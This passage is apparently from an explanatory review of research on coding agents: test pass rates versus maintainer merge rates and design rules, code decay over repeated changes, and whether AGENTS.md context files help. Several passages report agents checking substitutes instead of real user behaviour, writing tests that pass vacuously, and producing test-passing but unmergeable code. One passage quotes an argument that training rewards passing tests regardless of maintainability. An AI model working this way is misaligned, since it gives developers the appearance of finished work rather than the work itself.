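Passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether a patch followed the project's design rules. On the harder issues from SWE-Bench Pro, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passing patches followed every applicable rule, compared with 48% of its failing patches. For all seven agents, the statistical link between passing the tests and following the rules was close to zero.

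Four models broke 377 different rules between them on the SWE-Bench Pro issues, including 35 that all four broke. In one published example, a Django function locks a file so that two programs don't write to it at once, and reports whether the lock succeeded. The reviewers wanted the function to catch only the error that means another program holds the lock. The agent's patch caught a much broader class of errors, which could hide a real fault from the rest of the program.

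The results are somewhat less bleak than the headline figures, for two reasons. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfy the design rules, but the rest include patches to which no rule applied. Some of the developers' own gold patches also break the rules, so these projects don't require perfect compliance from people. The voting models also make mistakes, and agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample.

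Missing information explains only a small part of the violations. When the researchers gave agents the rules for each issue and told them to revise their first patch, the share of patches that broke a rule fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after the revision. In one case, the agent recognised that it should reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum, but made them a secondary option and sometimes still used its own code.

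Teams can turn some design rules into tests. Every task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with two working repairs. Both pass the ordinary test, but only one passes a second test for an engineering rule. Someone has to state the rule before anyone can write that second test, though. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes that whenever an expert rejects a plausible patch, the team store the patch in the repository as a test, together with the reason for the rejection. If the reason stays in a conversation, nothing in the repository will stop the next agent from proposing the same repair.

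### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches as pull requests in private copies of their projects. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, a program for building documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from Epoch AI's runs of five models on that benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. They were not told whether a person or an agent had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

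Reviewers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the developers' own gold patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They also rated the gold patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches. METR used the 68% as the standard for the agents:

adjusted merge rate = share of the agent's patches accepted ÷ share of gold patches accepted

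Maintainers accepted 68% of the gold patches, the human-written patches that the projects had merged, so an agent's acceptance rate is divided by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%. An adjusted rate of 100% would mean that they accept the agent's patches as often as the gold patches. Test scores need no adjustment, because every gold patch passes the tests.

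Before the adjustment, test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than merge rates. The published figures imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The adjustment divides the 23% by 68%, which raises it to about a third and narrows the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Allowing for sampling error in the agents' results, the gap is plausibly between about 19 and 30 points.

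METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate. With only 47 gold patches, the true rate could be between about 54% and 80%, and the gap would still be between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also remains under a more lenient standard, in which METR counted every test-passing patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents' scores were then still only about half as high as on the tests.

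The calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. Later audits found many more tasks with unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, so the assumption may slightly understate the agents' performance.

#### Why the maintainers refused

Only some of the rejections were about design. The maintainers could choose among three main reasons: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which includes ignoring the project's standards. The first two are errors in behaviour that the tests should have caught, such as the list assignment that failed when a list was assigned to itself.

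The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more test-passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 earned hardly any more merges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's patches passed the tests about as often as those of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their quality was clearly weaker than that of the Anthropic models' patches.

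The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the evidence that the gap is widening is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. In scikit-learn the gap narrowed. Test scores were higher than merge rates in all three projects, by 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect either stricter projects or stricter reviewers.

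#### What the result leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review. METR says its result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. The study also used only one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The review differed from ordinary work in ways that both helped and hurt the agents. The maintainers could not run automated checks because the projects were in an old state, and they knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. But METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which reviewers often demand.

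### Do newer models write code that maintainers accept?

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. The important difference is that maintainers write down in advance what a patch must achieve, and software applies these criteria, instead of maintainers reading the agents' patches. For the first version, in June 2026, Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. The agent gets a short description and the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the rest.

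Some of the grading addresses weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks:

- A model adapts the reference tests to names and wording in the agent's patch, so that a good solution doesn't fail over the name of a function.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code. Otherwise they don't test the fix.
- Limits on which files a patch may touch, and on how many lines it may change, catch unnecessary edits.
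- A model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria for quality.

The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that fails one. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch scores the share of all criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. The scores of the best models fell by about ten points, and those of several others by about twenty:

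| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Cognition says models still struggle to infer what the user intends, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

These scores are lower than the share of mergeable patches, because a patch that clears every blocker but misses some minor criteria earns less than full marks. Lu and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult tasks, and they don't report how often a human contributor would meet the criteria at the first attempt. METR's maintainers refused 32% of patches that their own projects had merged, so some of the shortfall may come from reviewers' ordinary strictness. Cognition sells coding agents, which gives it an interest in the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*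 takes its scores from Cognition's own leaderboard, so it doesn't check them independently. According to Epoch AI, a run in version 1.1 loses all credit if the agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Outside benchmarks, projects merge most of what agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and had the highest merge rate, 82.6%. The other four agents had a combined merge rate of about 51%, ranging from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 65.2% for Cursor.

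This is compatible with METR's result because the mix of work is different. The projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of speed improvements. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and a developer who uses one on their own project may merge the result themselves. Pull requests that weren't merged tended to be larger, and each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

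To find out why maintainers refuse agents' work, the researchers read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason. The grouping into five rows here separates poor fit from everything else:

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review before the request closed | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
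| Faulty code: failed checks (99), incorrect (19) or incomplete (15) | 133 | 24% |
| Poor fit: unwanted feature (24) or reviewers' instructions not followed (9) | 33 | 6% |
| Other: no working content (13), wrong description (7), licence (4), wrong branch (2) | 26 | 5% |

Two thirds of the rejections are therefore weak evidence about the code. A duplicate can reflect a lack of project context, since a contributor who followed the project would often know that somebody else was already working on the problem. It can also happen because one person started several agents on the same job, as when a maintainer replaces several pull requests with one that combines them.

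The 6% for poor fit is probably too low. Without the 228 unreviewed requests and the 142 duplicates, poor fit accounts for 17% of the remaining 192, and faulty code for 69%. Maintainers may also close a request that clearly doesn't belong in the project without comment, or never answer it, and the study would count it as unreviewed. The study has no category for code that works but ignores the project's conventions, so such complaints from reviewers had to go under another heading.

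Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes, which have a low merge rate. They sorted the reasons why 326 of these fixes failed into 12 categories. Both studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, so they aren't independent evidence.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when reviewers make specific requests and each round of changes brings the code closer to what the reviewers expect. METR's agents didn't revise their code in response to review, so its merge rates probably underestimate what the same models could achieve with a patient reviewer, though this would take more of the reviewer's time.

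### Reorganising code without changing what it does

Refactoring means improving how code is organised without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing five copies of a function with one. The purpose of such a task is good design, and tests can only confirm that nothing broke. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 70 refactoring tasks, 90 tasks that asked for new tests and 124 questions about how a codebase works. Professional engineers wrote the tasks and a list of yes-or-no criteria that a model checks.

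Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but met the required design criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed the tests and met the criteria on 48.6% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 in Codex did so on 44.3%. Agents were best at moving code to a more suitable place and had more trouble breaking up a large piece of code whose parts share data. Even the best model often failed to update every place that used the old code.

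One task from k6, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic, required the agent to replace a two-step procedure with a single function and delete the old code. Claude Opus 4.7 did both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but kept the old ones and their variables. Its patch also failed a hidden test, because the new function repeated work instead of reusing the result from the previous call. Without that second mistake, the patch might have passed every test and left the project with two ways of doing the same thing.

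The tests that agents write are a weak safeguard for whoever changes the code next. In a task from paperless-ngx, a document manager, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. Its tests still passed when the graders replaced the function with one that does nothing and returns zero, because GPT-5.4 had chosen a situation in which the correct function also has nothing to do. Agents usually tested what a function should do and rarely what it should leave unchanged.

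Questions about a codebase test whether an agent understands the design before it edits anything. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 40.8% of them fully. An answer fails if it misses any criterion, and questions have 10.5 criteria on average, so 40.8% corresponds to meeting each criterion about 92% of the time. One question concerned an email service that sometimes delivered replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the system, created two contacts with the same reply address and demonstrated the error, but its answer failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact.

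Agents in SWE Atlas could not use the project's history, because the researchers deleted it to stop them from finding the solutions. An agent in ordinary use could search old commits for the reasons behind a design. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the agents' work, including that of newer Claude models, though it agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 200 judgements. On a subset of 30 tasks of each kind, every new version of Claude Opus from 4.1 in August 2025 to 4.7 in April 2026 did better than the one before, including on refactoring.

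## Does code quality hold when an agent keeps changing the same project?

Most benchmarks start from human-written code, check one change and discard the result. In everyday work the change stays, and the next one builds on it. Agents that build on their own code complete fewer tasks, break features that used to work, and leave code that is more tangled and repetitive than most human projects. Experiments that compare agents' code with human code trace most of the drop in completed tasks to earlier mistakes that nobody caught, but these experiments cover only short series of small changes.

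### Choices that become expensive later

Suppose the marketplace company now has a retry job that checks the bank statement before it resends a payment. While an agent was writing the job, a programmer told it that the bank publishes each statement at nine in the morning, so the agent scheduled the job for half past nine but didn't record the reason in the code. Six months later, somebody asks for all scheduled jobs to run at six, before the office opens, and an agent in a new session moves the retry job with the others. The job now reads a statement that doesn't show last night's payments, and it pays some sellers twice. The tests still pass because they use a made-up statement that is always ready.

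Other early choices are easy to see in the code but take a lot of work to undo. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save work now but add work to every later change. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), a report on building software with an AI assistant, describes a developer who proposed putting the program's scoring rules in one central place. The assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and she let its advice override her own judgement. This caused no problems while the program had only one way of grading. Once it had more, each change to the rules had to be made in every copy.

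A test of a single change can't detect either problem, because the cost appears only when the next request arrives.

### How SlopCodeBench measures decay

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. One problem is to write a program that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that starts by building Python's rules into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

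At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left behind, but it never sees the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure itself.

Besides correctness, the benchmark measures two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, so that each additional "if" or loop adds about one:

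mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines and complexity 16, and two functions of 25 lines and complexity 4. The functions' masses are 16 × 10 = 160, 4 × 5 = 20 and 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200 = 80%. If the agent split the large function into four like the small ones, erosion would fall to zero.

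Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = duplicated or wasteful lines ÷ all lines

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 agents, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 first read the user's command-line options with a standard library function. By the eighth and last checkpoint, it had replaced this with a hand-written loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, and the function containing this code had grown from 38 lines to 240.

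Human projects also decay, but less than the agents' projects. In 473 open-source Python repositories, average erosion was 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of these repositories. Agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as human erosion did per commit, but that comparison makes people look better because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

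### Newer models write cleaner code but fail as often

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard of a company that funds the benchmark, adds models released since the paper. The first three columns give the share of the 196 checkpoints at which the program passed the tests:

| Model | All tests so far | This checkpoint's tests | Its core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
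| GPT-5.5 (best in the paper) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository, but the model completed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. All four models pass the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification mentions or shows, about two thirds of the time or more. Most of the loss comes from the other tests of the same checkpoint, which cover error handling and less obvious cases. An agent could fail those on a new program too, so a score of 16.3% reflects both decay and ordinary mistakes. It also counts one mistake several times, because the tests from each checkpoint carry over to all later ones.

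Some failures become more common as the project goes on. Averaged over the agents in the paper, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. The later specifications may simply be harder, though, and the benchmark doesn't test agents that start a late checkpoint from clean code.

Prompting models to write better code improved the code-quality measurements but not the test results. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt listing kinds of verbose and over-complicated code to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test up to that point also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A prompt to plan first had a similar effect. This suggests that tangled code is not the main reason agents fail later checkpoints,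 since code this much cleaner should otherwise have helped.

### HumanLayer's reruns and its abandoned codebase

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) reports that Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, reran part of SlopCodeBench with newer models, and that every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints (33.3%), and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. HumanLayer sells a programming environment for using agents on large, difficult codebases, so it profits if people believe that agents need supervision. The article also advertises Horthy's talk at the foundation's conference.

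The 33.3% is well above the 13% to 15% of checkpoints that the Sol models and Fable 5.1 complete on the full benchmark, but the problems were probably easier. Tabbit (2026), a third-party record of the experiment, names the six problems, and their checkpoints do add up to 30. Snorkel AI rates four of the six as easy, compared with 12 of all 36. Horthy warns that the sample is small and doesn't present the result as conclusive.

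For three or four months, HumanLayer let agents write software with little supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. They didn't, and HumanLayer archived the project after it had grown to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four separate processes that communicated in several different ways. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* (2026) dates the experiment to July 2025 and says the company went back to having people review the design before agents write code.

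This is the longest trial in this section and the only one with a real product. But it is a single case, reported by someone with a commercial interest. It used models that are now more than a year old, and no second team did the same work by hand for comparison.

Horthy gives two explanations. One is that agents imitate the patterns they find in a repository, so one poor choice leads to more like it. The other is that models are rewarded in training when the tests pass. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* quotes him as writing that "there is no penalty for eroding codebase maintainability". On that view, better instructions or a better harness can't solve the problem. The prompt experiment partly supports him. Most of the code started cleaner but kept decaying, although GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it had the list of things to avoid.

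### Seven months of changes to a real project

SlopCodeBench programs are small and new, whereas *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from established Python projects. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents try to develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests. An architect agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, which a programmer agent implements. The tests then run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

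After each round, the benchmark calculates how much of the distance the agents have covered:

progress = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) ÷ (tests passing in the newer version − tests passing at the start)

If 100 tests passed at the start, 150 pass in the newer version and 130 pass now, the round's score is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If the agents have broken more tests than they fixed and only 90 pass, the loss is divided by the original 100 tests, giving −10 ÷ 100 = −0.1. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, so an agent that makes quick gains and then gets stuck scores lower than one that keeps progressing.

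Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. But most of the 18 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. Over 20 rounds, an agent with a 93% chance of breaking nothing in each round has only about a one-in-four chance of breaking nothing at all (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23). An agent can therefore look reliable on single changes and still damage most projects that it works on for months.

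SWE-CI dates from March 2026 and doesn't include the strongest current models. It also can't show whether the agents' own earlier code made later rounds harder, because no run starts a later round from the developers' code instead.

### When an agent checks the wrong thing

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a user who starts with a rough request, tries the result and asks for more. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 repositories, and each task has two to eight stages. In the main setup, the agent receives a report when something it was asked to do doesn't work, and gets up to two attempts per stage to fix it. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps the whole conversation.

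The 12 models completed 64.1% of the tasks on average, and GPT-6 Astra did best with 72.1%. The average was 51.6% when agents received no reports on failed checks, and 40.3% when they received all the requirements at the start, in one session. When a request contained new information, agents built the new feature correctly at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. They were much worse at recovering from failures, and after a stage failed its checks and they received a report, they got everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. Of the features that had once worked, 11.4% failed a later check.

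The researchers then read the records of all 263 failed runs. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user does or checked a substitute. In one run, the agent tested an internal function for merging data, while the address that users connect to still ran the old code. Only one of the failures happened mainly because the agent couldn't find the right code.

One run by Grok 4.6 shows how a missed failure spreads. The task was to extend NextChat, a chat program, in six stages:

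1. The first version failed its checks. After a failure report, the agent repaired it and the stage passed.
2. While working on the second request, the agent introduced an error, "message.content is not iterable". JavaScript reports this when a program tries to go through a value item by item and the value doesn't allow it.
3. In the remaining four stages, the agent added features for profiles, launching, status and themes. The error stayed in the program the whole time.
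4. At the end, one of the six groups of requirements passed. The researchers counted 15 occasions on which something that had worked stopped working.

From the second stage on, the agent was adding features to a program that no longer ran properly. Testing the program after each change, the way a user would, should have exposed the error right after the edit that introduced it.

The 75.3% figure doesn't prove that poor checking caused the failures. Feng and colleagues read only the unsuccessful runs, so they can't say how often successful agents skipped the same checks. If half of the successful agents also skipped them, skipping would explain much less than the figure suggests.

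#### Parts of a program that disagree

On the nine tasks that no model solved, the most common main cause of failure was inconsistent state, meaning that different parts of the program held conflicting versions of the same information. It accounted for 35 of the 108 failed runs on these tasks (32.4%), but only 4 of the 155 failures (2.6%) on tasks that at least one model solved.

A task on the drawing program Excalidraw shows how such conflicts can arise. A user asks for a blur effect on shapes. The program has to draw the blur on the screen, save it with the file, restore it when the file is reopened and include it in exported images. If an agent changes only the drawing code, the blur looks right on the screen but is missing from exported images. The bookkeeping error in the payments example is similar, because one service records a payment as new when another has already subtracted it.

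The 32.4% comes from only nine tasks, each run 12 times, so three tasks that nearly always fail in this way would be enough to produce it. The researchers also had no successful run to compare these failures with, so they had to infer the causes from the requests, the code and the observed errors.

### Uncaught mistakes, messy code or forgotten reasons?

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent the same later task twice, once on human code and once on its own. The tasks came from 100 series of three real changes in 50 Python projects. They tested five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

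Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). Two thirds of the projects that agents had already changed were failing tests from earlier tasks before the new task began, and the gap was concentrated in these projects. In one case, an agent's first change split a text into lines incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code. When the agents' earlier code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task by accident, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference within the range of chance.

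Forgotten reasons can't explain much of this loss. Two outside reviewers had confirmed that every hidden test checked something the instructions required, so the first mistake in a series was usually a failure to follow instructions. The remaining question is whether code that passes its tests can still cause problems.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can be harder to maintain. They deleted the contents of certain functions in existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the original tests. They then had an agent fix a real issue from a benchmark, starting from either the rewritten or the human version. Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent's success rate was lower on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points, higher in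 three and equal in one. In 454 cases only one of the two versions led to a correct fix, and it was the human version in 64.3% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Complexity didn't explain the difference, which fits the result of the prompt experiment. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checks its input and handles errors. The original developers had made choices about such cases that no test covered, and the rewritten functions handled them differently. Those choices are a modest form of design intent that the human code still contained, even if nobody had written down the reasons.

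The two studies have conflicting results for code that passes its tests, and several differences between them could explain this. Patel and colleagues used models from 2025 and early 2026 and ran each combination once. Pan and colleagues studied small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and changes with a median of 17 lines. Three such changes may be too few for messy code to matter. HumanLayer's project was about 20 times as large and grew for months.

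If uncaught mistakes are the main problem, more testing should help, and *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports that it does. Its author, an engineer, has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce much better software than any workflow that relied on review. The testing includes fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of generated input to try to make it fail. This is the experience of one person, who spent ten years at a company whose testing methods happen to suit agents.

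Testing would have caught the error in NextChat, but not the retry job that moved to six o'clock, unless somebody had written a test for when the bank publishes its statement. Nobody has measured how often agents undo a choice because they don't know the reason for it. A record of the reasons is not enough, since FeatureLoop's agents kept the whole conversation and still broke working features, and agents that took over projects with complete message histories did no better. Researchers could measure how much a record helps by running SlopCodeBench with and without a note at each checkpoint that explains the earlier design choices, which none of these studies did.

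## Do written instructions for agents close the gap?

Many teams write down what agents need to know about a project in a context file that every agent will read, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In experiments, these files change how agents work, but the studies that counted solved tasks with and without a project's own file found no clear gain. Most of the files repeat information that an agent could have found in the repository on its own. Supplying facts that the repository doesn't contain has helped much more, but those facts are harder to keep up to date.

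### What a context file holds and when an agent reads it

A context file is ordinary text, often a page or two long. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of about 2,300 such files. About two thirds describe how the code is structured and how to run it, but only 14.5% mention security, and the same share mention performance. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census in which 74% of the instructions to agents came without a reason.

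A context file for the payments service might contain these lines:

| Line in the file | Where else an agent could find it |
|---|---|
| Run the tests with `make test-payments`. | The project's build files |
| Scheduled jobs belong in the `jobs` folder. | The existing jobs |
| Bookkeeping subtracts the amount again for every PayoutSent message. | The bookkeeping code, if the agent looks there |
| Check the bank statement before resending an order, because the bank ignores reference numbers. | An old review on GitHub |
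| Payouts must stay below 200,000 euros a day. | Nowhere, since only the finance team knows it |

An agent could have found the information in the top three lines by reading the code, but not the information in the bottom two.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts a session by reading the context files in the current folder and every folder above it, and adds them to the prompt after its own standing instructions. It adds a context file from a subfolder only when the agent first opens a file there. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes similar loading on demand in Mistral Vibe and OpenCode. After Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it rereads the project's main context file from disk, so those instructions survive when others may be lost.

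Anthropic recommends keeping instruction files under 200 lines, because longer files take up more of the context window and agents follow them less reliably. It suggests adding a line when the agent repeats a mistake or when a reviewer catches something the agent should have known. Claude Code can write a first version by analysing the code, but that file will mostly contain what the agent could have read anyway. Another Claude Code command suggests cutting folder layouts and architecture overviews from existing files while keeping pitfalls, rationale and unusual conventions.

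### Do agents with a context file solve more tasks?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared agents that had no context file with agents that had one. They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task three times: without a file, with a file that an agent had generated, and with the developers' own file. The resolve rates were:

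| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a difference larger than chance could produce, although the developers' files did better than the generated ones. Generated files also made no difference on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, and they raised the cost per task by 20% there and 23% on the new benchmark.

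The agents read and followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. But they didn't reach the files relevant to the task any sooner, even though most of the instruction files included an overview of the project.

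Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated instruction files mostly repeat the project's documentation. To check, they deleted the documentation after generating the files and ran the agents again, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Without the documentation, the generated files raised the resolve rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. Generated files are therefore most useful in projects with little other documentation.

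The benchmark couldn't have measured much of what a good context file adds. An agent that had seen the original patch wrote a detailed specification for each task, and the tests were meant to accept any solution that met it. The researchers also loosened the tests for 25 tasks, where they had required unstated details such as the wording of an error message. A rule that appeared only in the context file would therefore rarely have decided whether a patch passed.

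The rewritten descriptions had a much larger effect than the context files. On SWE-bench tasks without a context file, GPT-5.2's score rose from 57.0% with the original descriptions to 70.8% with the rewritten ones, and the Qwen model's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The rewritten descriptions contained information about the desired result that was not in the repository.

### Do they work faster?

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured speed. They ran Codex on 124 tasks from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. Each task was based on a merged pull request of at most 100 changed lines. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the model wrote 17% less text.

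Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs, but the two studies counted different things. Most of an agent's cost comes from the text it reads, and the median run with a context file used about 1% more tokens in total. The average fell by 10%, mainly because a few very expensive runs became cheaper. Lulla and colleagues also used smaller tasks, on which an agent may have less reason to run the extra tests and searches recommended in a context file.

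Lulla and colleagues read 50 of the patches to check that the agents had made a serious attempt, but they did not test whether the patches were correct, so the study can't show whether the faster runs solved as many tasks. Most of the instruction files described the project, its structure and its conventions. An agent could have worked out much of this from the code, and Lulla and colleagues suspect that the files saved time because the agents didn't have to.

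### An experiment with two agents and three ways of supplying context

In July 2026, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile the two results. The experiment used 17 tasks from three Python projects: pdm, which manages software packages; firebase-admin-python, a library for Google's Firebase cloud service; and opshin, a compiler. Each agent got the description of a merged pull request and had to pass that pull request's tests, which it couldn't see. Khatri supplied context in three ways:

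- With no context, the agent had only the code.
- With constant context, the full text of AGENTS.md was in the prompt from the start.
- With context on demand, the agent could open short wiki pages about the project, and the prompt told it where they were.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17. Every combination ran three times, which gave 288 runs with a valid result:

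| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Constant | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| On demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

The number of passing runs differs by one for Claude Code and by at most three for Codex. Khatri also looked at four tasks that Codex solved in some runs but not others, where extra information had the best chance of making a difference. Codex passed 58% of its runs on these tasks without context and 42% with either kind of context, a difference of two runs out of 12.

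#### What the near misses lacked

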